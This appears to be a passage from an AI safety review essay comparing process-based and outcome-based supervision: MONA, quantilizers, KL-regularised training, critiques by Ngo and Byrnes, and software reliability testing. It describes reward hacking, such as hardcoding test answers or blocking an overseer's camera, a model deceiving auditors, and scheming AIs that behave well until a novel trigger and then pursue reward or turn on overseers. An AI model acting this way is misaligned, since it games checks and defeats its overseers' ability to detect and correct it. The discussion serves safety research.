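Farquhar and colleagues claim that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step reward hacking, not that it makes such hacks impossible. A short-sighted agent might take a first step that looks good by itself, then find that it can exploit the result. Richard Ngo, who has argued against short-sighted training, raises the possibility that a model could also pursue long-term aims it acquired in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues have no proof that covers either case, but they think that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than training a system to look for one, which seems right.

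MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacks. In the coding task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Anyone who read the program would see this. Farquhar and colleagues make what they call a pragmatic argument that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. A longer sequence gives the agent more strategies and more chances to reach situations nobody has seen before. Its early steps can also undermine the checks on later ones, as when the agent blocks the camera.

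The case for MONA therefore combines a claim about frequency, that multi-step hacks should become rarer, with a claim about predictability, that overseers should find the remaining failures easier to catch. The experiments support the first claim in small settings but do not test the second, since nobody measured how often reviewers catch either kind of hack. The total number of failures could even rise if the overseer's approval guides the agent so poorly that it often fails at the task.

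The second claim depends heavily on what counts as a step. If a step is one email, a reviewer can probably judge it. If a step is a whole software release, it can contain a hack that would otherwise have taken many steps, and MONA doesn't protect against that. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. They don't know how small that would be for a system far more capable than people.

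A system trained with MONA can do more than copy people. If the approval accurately reflects how much reward an expert would earn after each action, the system will earn at least as much measured reward as the expert. But as mentioned earlier, even when MONA works, the system would probably miss strategies like AlphaGo's Move 37.

Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 to increase monitoring rather than use MONA on the systems of the time. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still notice reward hacks and correct the reward. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a few disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to find them all. Their advice therefore holds only while developers can find and fix hacks before the hacks do serious damage.

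### Limiting harm without foreseeing it

MONA gives developers no figure for how much harm an approved action might do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, proposed a method that provides one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as the "quantilizer". A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top tenth. When q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q shrinks, it comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring action the person might ever take.

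The limit on harm follows from how much more likely a quantilizer can make any one action. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D. The quantilizer drops all the others, so it has to multiply the remaining probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to one. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets a smaller share.) So for every action,

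Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does and that the score leaves out. Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful, but the harm must never be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

Suppose a city wants software to set its traffic lights. One in 1,000 of its engineers' plans blocks ambulances and does £100,000 of harm, so the expected harm is £100 per plan. The software ranks plans by average journey time, which doesn't show whether ambulances are blocked. In the worst case, all the harmful plans are in the top tenth. A 0.1-quantilizer would then choose a harmful plan one time in 100, and the expected harm would be £1,000. With q at 0.01, the expected harm could reach £10,000. With q at 0.001, the software might choose a harmful plan every time, just as it might if it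 always took the plan with the shortest journeys.

No other method can guarantee the same limit and have a higher expected score. If a method were more than 1/q times as likely as the engineers to take some action, and that action were the only harmful one, the method would break the limit. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within the limit by raising the highest-scoring actions to exactly 1/q times their original probability.

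The limit weakens quickly if the software makes a series of choices and quantilizes each one separately. Suppose the city changes its lights in six stages, and at each stage the engineers would pick the top-scoring option one time in ten. Each of these options is harmless alone, but all six together cut off the hospital. Engineers who choose independently at each stage would cut it off one time in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the top option at every stage, so it is certain to cut it off. Over n steps, the factor can reach (1/q)^n, or 10^6 in this example. The city could avoid this by having the software choose among complete six-stage plans. The factor would then stay at ten, and the chance of cutting off the hospital would be at most one in 100,000. But the software would need a trusted distribution of complete plans, which may be much harder to obtain. An overseer who approves steps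 one at a time faces a similar danger if nobody considers their combined effect.

The requirement that harm never be negative is also strict, because some of the engineers' plans might have benefits that the score leaves out, such as quieter streets near schools. If these benefits offset the harm from blocked ambulances on average, the engineers' record looks harmless, but a quantilizer could select the harmful plans and drop the beneficial ones. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if such benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee at all, and plain imitation offers the best guarantee.

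Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the aim was for it to stay upright and move. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better at the real aim than agents that maximised the score. They did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, with q at 0.01, but somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied.

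Carey points out that, in practice, a quantilizer has to learn from a sample of the trusted behaviour and can only approximate the ideal choice. Small values of q make this worse because they leave few examples to learn from. The top hundredth of the 380 recorded pinball games, for instance, is about four games.

### When the trusted distribution is a learned copy

For most tasks, nobody can write down how likely a person is to take each possible action, so a developer has to train a model to imitate people and use it as the trusted distribution. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limits of this kind become unreliable when the trusted distribution is such a model.

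Imitation training penalises a model heavily for treating something people do as nearly impossible, but much less for giving a small probability to something people never do. Suppose the city's engineers would never cut off the hospital, but the model that imitates them gives this a chance of one in 100,000. Testing 10,000 of the model's plans would probably not reveal the problem. A quantilizer with q at 0.001 could raise the chance to one in 100. This would still be within the quantilizer's limit, because the limit is a multiple of the harm the imitating model would do, even though the engineers themselves would do none.

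Cohen and colleagues make the argument for a closely related method. When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they penalise it for drifting from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the new model and its probability under the original, averaged over the new model's actions. A quantilizer's divergence from its trusted distribution is never more than log(1/q), because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely.

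Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of how people behave and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any explanation that fits the data so far, the imitator must also consider a version that adds "until some new event occurs, and after that, maximise the reward". The event has never happened, so the data can't count against this version, and its only disadvantage is its extra length. If the addition takes ten bits, the longer version gets about a thousandth of the original explanation's weight. An agent can therefore wait for a suitable new event and then pursue nearly the highest possible reward, while staying fairly close to the imitator in KL divergence. This holds even if the people being imitated would never behave that way. More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

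Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by training a language-model agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral, the original model, wrote the student's replies and was also the model the agent was meant to stay close to. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent learned to say nothing and get silence back. The first few silences used up most of its allowed divergence, and staying silent after that added almost none.

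One version of the agent had a divergence limit of 10 for the whole conversation, which corresponds to a quantilizer with q of about 1/22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. So the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates humans. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to this agent's about 85% of the time.

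Silence is a mild failure, and the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. No one could build the ideal imitator in the theorem, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems they used were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The objection also matters less for a quantilizer that selects only mildly. If the copy gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in 100,000, a 0.1-quantilizer can raise it to no more than one in 10,000. But a developer who wants much better results than people achieve will be tempted to use small values of q, which magnify the copy's errors most.

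Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than a person to take a given action, so staying close to the imitator's behavior is at least as safe as staying close to a person's. When the explanations assign different probabilities, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Some potential failures would then become requests for help that an overseer can see. In theory, the requests become rare over time, but in 2024 the researchers had no practical way to build such an imitator.

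## The case against relying on endorsement

Some critics think neither claim justifies relying on endorsement. One objection is that trust in a system should rest on its measured record of success, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Another is that approving a capable system's steps doesn't make its failures predictable, because the problem may lie in the planning behind those steps.

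### Trials before explanations

The argument for judging methods by their measured records comes partly from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although nobody is sure why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge diagnostic AI in the same way, by how accurate it proves to be. Structural engineers, he says, can explain their decisions about a bridge because they understand the relevant causes almost completely, but medical knowledge is far less complete. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), which urges doctors to avoid opaque AI, calls London's argument the best objection to its own position.

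London also gives examples of treatments that failed, which bear more directly on endorsed methods. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, reasoning that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants taking beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate. Drug developers try to choose drugs using what they know about how diseases work, but roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

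In these cases, experts understood and approved the reasoning before they saw the results, as endorsement requires, and the reasoning misled them. London's examples are therefore evidence against the frequency claim in fields where the theories are weak. The maths experiments described earlier don't refute this, because people know very well what makes a step in a maths problem correct.

The best philosophical reply is that a good record in one setting may not hold in another. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that doctors can't assume a diagnostic program will work in a new hospital, as they often do with a drug that worked in a trial. The program may fail if the new hospital labels its data differently, treats a different mix of patients or uses another kind of camera. He cites programs that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, many of which turned out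 to rely on text printed on the images, the images' edges or the position of patients' shoulders. A rebuttal to London quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) adds that performance can drop severely even at another hospital in the same city.

A defender of London could answer that each hospital should run its own tests. Grote concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to work in new places. Developers could instead train it on more varied data or remove the misleading features. He doubts that either would be enough alone, because medical datasets are small, privacy rules limit sharing, and there are usually too many misleading features to remove. His reply is a good reason not to trust a record made under other conditions, but it doesn't show that approval could replace a record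 made under the conditions in which the program will be used.

Understanding can still reveal problems that more testing would miss. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true of past patients, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld it from asthmatics, whose lives it had been saving. Further tests on the same kind of records would only have confirmed the prediction, while a doctor who saw the pattern could have spotted the danger immediately. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who reported the case, chose a less accurate model whose predictions for asthmatics they could correct.

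*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) rejects the comparison with drugs for a similar reason. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because controlling how such a machine fails takes some knowledge of how it works. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate as a team. Both points favour the predictability claim, but they concern explanations of a finished program. They leave open whether training a program on approved steps would make its failures equally clear.

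### The record of end-to-end training

Ought conceded in 2022 that the history of AI research favours outcome supervision. Researchers in computer vision and language processing first built systems from separate, structured stages, then replaced them with systems trained end to end, meaning that training adjusts every part together to improve the final result. By then, the structured systems performed much worse, and nobody at Ought knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and that their researchers preferred training on outcomes even where it worked worse.

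Ought hoped that systems built from understandable parts might still protect themselves. One part would review every proposed change and reject any that blurred another part's role, even if the change improved the overall score. Ought admitted that this could protect only individual systems, and only if parts with a definite role were fairly clearly distinct from parts without one.

A commenter on the post asked why developers would add such a rule when they were under pressure to raise the score. The commenter thought separate parts were more likely to survive because they are cheap. A company building a robotic arm could buy a general vision network and a general movement network, and share the cost of training them with many other customers. That seems more plausible, but it would preserve only the boundary between the two networks, and each could still be as opaque as any other network.

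This record is strong evidence against building a system from separately trained stages, at least when the goal is a high benchmark score. It is weaker evidence against grading the reasoning of a single large model, because that method needs no hand-built stages and has worked well in maths. Benchmark scores measure how often a system succeeds, so they don't test the claim about predictability.

Another commenter on Ought's post also challenged that claim. This commenter expected to predict a trained system's failures better, knowing the outcome it was trained for and its training environment, than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, people may understand each part of a system and still predict its overall behaviour less well than someone who knows only what it was optimised to do.

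### Approved steps and hidden thinking

Steven Byrnes doubts that approving an AI's steps would reveal what it might do later. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), he examines the version of process supervision that leaves the AI's thinking hidden. He now treats this version as the same idea as MONA.

Byrnes accepts that the method blocks one route to disaster, in which an AI improperly gains a little money or influence, which helps it do its task, is rewarded, and so learns to do more of the same. The AI could still learn to mislead its auditors about a proposal, but Byrnes considers this much less bad than learning to manipulate people into helping it escape.

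Byrnes's remaining worry is an AI that behaves well throughout training and then turns on its overseers. To produce good proposals, the AI has to plan ahead, invent strategies, notice what it is confused about and predict what auditors will approve. He thinks these are most or all of the abilities it would need for a dangerous plan of its own.

He also expects the AI to develop preferences about the future. Auditors judge a step partly by what they expect it to lead to, so an AI that cares about those consequences will tend to do well in audits, and training will strengthen the preference. This could be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. An overseer might see only sensible steps until the AI met a situation unlike its training, and by then it could be too late to correct it.

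Byrnes would rather intervene directly on an AI's motivations, using some way of reading its internal workings. He sees two promising routes to this, one of which involves figuring out how human social instincts work. He doesn't think process supervision makes either route noticeably easier.

He feels more strongly about how much work auditing takes. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from many similar proposals. Telling them apart could take almost as much work as doing the project. The auditor can't leave the choice to the AI, because training has rewarded it only for how each step looks in an audit, and it may not be trying to build an aeroplane that flies.

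Collecting information is especially hard to supervise in this way. An AI working on laser sensors might propose buying a $225 safety standard because it is unsure of the rules. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but can't tell whether the AI is, so training can't reliably teach the AI to seek the information it actually lacks. Byrnes concludes that the loss of capability might be "potentially infinite", because an AI trained like this may be unable to do anything significant.

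These conclusions depend on how people build advanced AI. Byrnes assumes actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world, learns to judge how good different situations are, and uses both to choose its actions, much as he thinks the human brain does. He warns that his view might not apply to language models. He would mostly expect an AI trained almost entirely to imitate human writing to make plans that are typical of people, but he doubts that such training could produce AI powerful enough to transform the world. Language models that also receive a lot of reinforcement learning fall somewhere between these cases.

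The objection also assumes that the AI does a lot of hidden thinking between proposals. If it did only a little, Byrnes would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal, but he would also doubt that the AI could do much useful work. Finally, the laser example assumes that nobody can read the AI's uncertainty from its internal workings.

Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the proposal Byrnes was criticising, never meant it as a guarantee against dangerous planning. He told Byrnes in a reply that he merely hopes an AI might not develop unintended behaviour if training doesn't specifically reinforce it. He also considers goal misgeneralisation noticeably less likely to cause trouble than rewarding an AI for pursuing unintended outcomes. He may be right about how often such failures happen, but that doesn't help an overseer predict when one will happen, so Byrnes's objection to the predictability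 claim still applies.

The best reply to the concern that relying on endorsement limits what an agent can do comes from a 2025 post on MONA by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, three of the researchers who developed it. They point out that overseers can get help judging a step. The agent can explain why the step is valuable, a language model can assess it, or people can spend thousands of hours researching its likely effects. The agent could then use strategies that no person had thought of, as long as it could explain them.

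In the comments under the post, one of the researchers discusses an agent that books restaurant tables. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking link, but would then approve going back. The agent would waste some time but still book the table.

This answers the suggestion that such agents would be useless at everything, but not the aeroplane example, where the auditor lacks months of context. Someone overseeing a restaurant booking can see everything relevant on the screen. The language-model experiments on MONA had only two steps, so they don't test this difficulty. Thousands of hours of research might overcome it, but Byrnes already allows for audits that thorough and objects to their expense. Farquhar and colleagues think it is probably worth giving up very good but incomprehensible plans when AI is far more capable than people.

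### Planning that returns through approval

Richard Ngo argued in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020) that short-sighted training has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. In such training, an overseer judging an email must predict its effects before anyone has replied. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give the email no reward, wait for the reply, and reward or penalise what follows. Training then attributes that reward or penalty to the email. AlphaGo's developers needed only a rule for recognising a win. Ngo thinks the program might have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of every move.

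His argument about safety begins with a piece of mathematics. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the same actions optimal if it uses the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. For example, suppose there is no discount, an action earns 5 points of approval, and the best action after it would earn 4. An ordinary reward of 1 for the earlier action has the same effect, because ordinary training adds the 4 points still to come.

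For any system of approval, some ordinary reward favours the same behaviour. If the overseer approves actions according to how much good they will do in the long run, the agent has to work out their long-run effects to score well. This brings back the long-range planning that training the agent one step at a time was supposed to remove.

Ngo thinks this could also bring back manipulation. He imagines an AI that writes a bestselling novel and receives approval for one paragraph at a time. To judge the opening, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, which the AI plans to fill with pro-AI propaganda. Predicting those later paragraphs in detail might sway the overseer to approve the opening a little more. An overseer who can't predict them won't be swayed, but also can't reward other plans that depend on such details, such as building a rocket, which may require particular bolts months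 before anyone uses them.

Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, agreed in the comments that predicting consequences is a handicap and that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. But he argued that small mistakes in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, whereas small mistakes in approval probably won't. In one experiment, a simulated racing boat learned to go round in circles because this earned points. A person judging each move wouldn't have approved of the circling. Another commenter added that a dangerous plan would need approval at many separate steps. Ngo replied that these approvals aren't independent if the overseer judges every step by the same expected result, and that a careful overseer could also notice circling during ordinary training.

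Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thinks they often can, because people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. Ngo thinks this won't work for new strategies, since nobody has rules of thumb for them. Shah conceded that overseers would probably have to focus on consequences if the agent were smarter than them, so his argument is weakest for the systems that people would find hardest to predict. But he expected the overseer to stay ahead with help from AI, for instance by hearing two systems debate each proposal.

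Joe Carlsmith shares part of Ngo's worry in his report on scheming (when an AI pretends to be aligned during training so it can gain power later). He thinks training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop motives for scheming, even if each training episode is short.

In their later post, Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained with MONA "behaves in a much more predictable way", because its foresight comes from the overseer's predictions and training rewards only strategies that made sense to a person.

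This answers part of Ngo's objection. His equation shows that an ordinary reward could match any system of approval, but developers usually choose rewards because the results are easy to measure. In the MONA coding experiment, models given the same feedback learned to cheat only under ordinary reinforcement learning, so how training assigns credit evidently matters in practice.

But in the loan experiment, hacking returned once approval depended on outcomes, which supports Ngo's warning about what approval contains. Overseers will want to base approval on outcomes when a step is hard to judge. Farquhar and colleagues also call Ngo's worry reasonable and offer no guarantee against it. Their claim about predictability therefore covers only the strategies that training rewards, and an agent may not keep to them in every new situation.

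### Three disputed questions

The sides in this debate disagree about what a safety argument has to show. London cares most about accuracy in careful tests, while Grote also wants to know what that accuracy depends on. Neither standard would satisfy Byrnes, who wants a strong reason to believe that the AI does not want to do harm, because an AI could pass every test and still cause a disaster later.

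The sources disagree about whether people can foresee the failures of a system whose steps they approve. Ought expects that they can because they know what each part is for, and Farquhar and colleagues expect the same because training rewards only plans that people can follow. But the failed treatments London describes suggest that even experts who understand a method can be badly wrong about its results.

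Finally, they disagree about whether failures that people can foresee today will stay foreseeable as developers train systems harder and make them more capable. Ought expects strong pressure to train all the parts together, which would make it less clear what each part does. Ngo expects overseers who want competitive systems to end up judging predicted outcomes. Byrnes thinks that process supervision may leave performance unchanged or even improve it today, and greatly reduce it only as AI grows far more powerful. Good results from current systems are therefore only weak evidence against his view.

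## Which of the two claims a safety argument needs

A safety case has to show that few enough serious failures get past the overseers. How many get past depends on how often the system fails and whether the overseers know where to look. The example below uses invented figures, chosen to give the process-supervised system the worse average.

A company wants software to pay its suppliers' invoices. System A, trained by process supervision, pays the wrong amount on 8% of invoices. Most of these errors (7.6 of the 8 percentage points) are on foreign-currency invoices, which make up 15% of the total and which any clerk can recognise. System B, trained only on whether past payments were correct, pays the wrong amount on 2% of invoices, and its errors follow no pattern.

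If nobody reviews the payments, B fails a quarter as often as A. But suppose the company can afford to have clerks check 15% of invoices before the money goes out, and the clerks catch every mistake they see. With A, they check the foreign invoices, which leaves a residual failure rate (the share of tasks that fail and that review doesn't catch) of 0.4%. With B, no invoice looks more suspect than any other, so checking 15% of them removes 15% of the failures and leaves 1.7%. The clerks would have to check 80% of B's invoices to match A.

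Real clerks miss things. If they catch a share c of the failures they see, the residual rates in percentage points are

A: 8 − 7.6c

B: 2 − 0.3c

A has the lower error rate after review only when c, the share of errors the clerks catch in the invoices they check, is above about 82%. If they catch 70%, the error rate is 2.7% with A and 1.8% with B. Whether real reviewers catch enough errors is an empirical question. A's failures also have to stay concentrated on foreign invoices, where the company expects them. If less than about 79% of them are on foreign invoices, A has the higher error rate even with perfect clerks.

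The argument for A therefore includes the frequency claim that A rarely fails on the invoices nobody checks. It fails on about one in 210 of these, compared with one in 50 for B. If the company knew only that A often fails on foreign invoices, it would have no good reason to leave the others unchecked.

Knowing where A fails is useful even without any clerks. The company could use A for invoices in pounds and B for foreign ones, which would bring the failure rate down to 0.7%, much lower than with either system alone.

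### Severe failures

The comparison so far treats all failures alike. Suppose a wrong payment usually costs £100 to put right. Over a million invoices with perfect clerks, A leaves 4,000 failures, which cost £400,000, and B leaves 17,000, which cost £1.7 million. But suppose one of A's 4,000 failures sends a fraudster £5 million that the company never recovers, while B makes no such mistake. A's losses then come to about £5.4 million, so B is the better choice, although A's residual failure rate is still 0.4%. Any single loss above about £1.3 million would have the same effect.

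If the fraudulent invoice had been in a foreign currency, a clerk would have stopped the payment. The company therefore needs to know where A's severe failures occur, as well as where most of its failures occur.

The company could also limit the damage without predicting anything. If its bank requires a director's signature for any payment above £10,000, the fraudster gets at most £10,000 from one payment and A is clearly better again. The limit would also have to cover the day's total, because 500 payments of £10,000 add up to the same £5 million.

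This limit would work equally well for B. Some bounds come from how a system chooses its actions, as with the quantilizer, but many come from the system's surroundings. A developer who relies on a payment limit can't count it as a benefit of process supervision.

### What testing can show

The company could learn from only a thousand test invoices that A fails much more often than B and that nearly all of A's failures are on foreign invoices. But a test of that size would almost certainly not reveal a mistake that happens once in a million invoices.

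If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. For example, processing 3,000 invoices without a failure supports a limit of one in 1,000, and a limit of one in a million would take three million.

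For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accordingly give 4,602 failure-free demands (occasions on which the system has to act) as enough to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. They note that this assumes the testers recognise every failure and the tests represent real use. Both assumptions are harder to defend for an AI system doing work that people struggle to check, since a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the failures. The trials also have to be independent. If all 3,000 invoices came from the same ten suppliers, they would be weak evidence about how the system handles invoices from an eleventh.

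Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that each of an airliner's critical systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on each aircraft.

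Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it only even odds of running another t hours without failing. The observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of surviving another billion.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

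Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first fix and below 0.1% after the sixth. But if the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

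Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing could be enough. Similarly, if an AI system makes a few important decisions a year, a developer could simulate thousands of them overnight. But someone also has to judge whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes much longer than running the test. Judging thousands of research plans or business strategies could take far longer than producing them.

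### What understanding adds to testing

Understanding a system can make the same tests more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, consider someone who is already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults. After n hours without a failure, this person can expect about another 10n hours without one, whereas someone with no prior opinion has even odds of another n. Process supervision could help a safety case in this way if the developer's knowledge of the approved steps justifies that much confidence before testing begins.

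Approval doesn't justify it automatically. Littlewood and Strigini ask how much to trust a new product when the method used to develop it has always succeeded before. Starting from no opinion, after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

A developer who had trained ten safe systems by process supervision could therefore be about 92% confident in the eleventh. That is useful evidence, but it leaves an 8% chance that the new system doesn't meet its safety requirement. Littlewood and Strigini think even this formula is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

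Littlewood and Strigini also criticise aviation authorities for assessing whether software developers had followed good practice, because nobody could measure such low failure rates. They think this falls far short of the assurance required. A safety case that cited process supervision only as good practice would have the same weakness.

Another common response is to add a second safeguard. Butler and Finelli describe three separately written programs that vote on each output. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of them will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

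Reviewers could also fail together. Two clerks who each miss 10% of wrong payments would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but as many as 10% if both fell for the same convincing invoices. Testing might not reveal the difference. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that fail together about once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that such failures were hundreds of times rarer than they were.

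A different kind of safeguard can lower the level of reliability that developers must demonstrate for software. At the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, the original safety plan required the computerised protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. As Bishop and colleagues recount, experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler protection system that didn't rely on software. Later tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence. Developers of AI systems could use simple external limits in the same way, so that the reliability they need is low enough to demonstrate by testing.

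### The argument may be wrong

When testing can't show that severe failures are rare enough, a developer might argue that they can occur only in known places, each with a safeguard. The invoice company might reason that A follows steps its accountants understand, that these steps can go badly wrong only on foreign invoices, and that clerks check all of those. It might then conclude that the chance of an unchecked severe failure is one in a billion per invoice, which would take three billion failure-free invoices to show by testing alone.

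But there may be a mistake in the company's reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this problem for global catastrophes, including the fear that experiments at particle colliders might endanger humanity. They point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability of failure is

P(failure if sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if flawed) × P(flawed).

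For example, a report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The reader's overall estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's.

One in 1,000 may be too low an estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Papers can also have serious flaws without being retracted.

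Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those in the theory, the model and the calculation, and the invoice company could make any of these. Its theory that A fails badly only where currencies are involved might be wrong. Its list of invoice types might omit refunds, or it might have miscounted the failures in testing.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and that, if it is, A makes an unchecked severe mistake once in every 10,000 invoices. This doubt alone adds one in a million to the probability of a severe failure on the next invoice, which is the rate at which the £5 million fraud made A worse than B. Lowering the claimed probability of failure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

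Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, make the same point about engineering. If an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and sure that it fails at most once in 1,000 even if that claim is wrong, the upper bound on the risk is about

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong approved safety assessments can be. To lower the bound in their formula, a developer has to become more confident in the argument or make failures less likely if the argument is wrong. A payment limit would instead make those failures less costly.

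The same kind of doubt matters much less for ordinary failures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that A's failures are scattered evenly instead of clustering on foreign invoices. Checking 15% of the invoices would then leave a failure rate of 6.8% instead of 0.4%. Given that chance, the company should expect a rate of about 0.7%, which is still better than B's 1.7%. A does worse than B only if the chance is above about 20%. A moderately reliable forecast of where failures fall can therefore be good enough for deciding what to review, but not for ruling out a disaster.

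Ord and colleagues recommend reducing the doubt with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Experience can also reduce it. If the invoice company's argument has the flaw described above, A should make about three severe mistakes in 30,000 unchecked invoices. If it makes none, the company can lower its estimate of the chance of that flaw from 1% to about 0.05%. But a flaw that causes severe mistakes less often might still be undetected. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is initially 80% confident in a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 would need 1,000 accident-free demands to support an upper bound of one in 10,000. The company has to use the system to collect this experience while the doubt remains, which is reasonable only if it can tolerate the failures that might occur.

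### When the average is enough

Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

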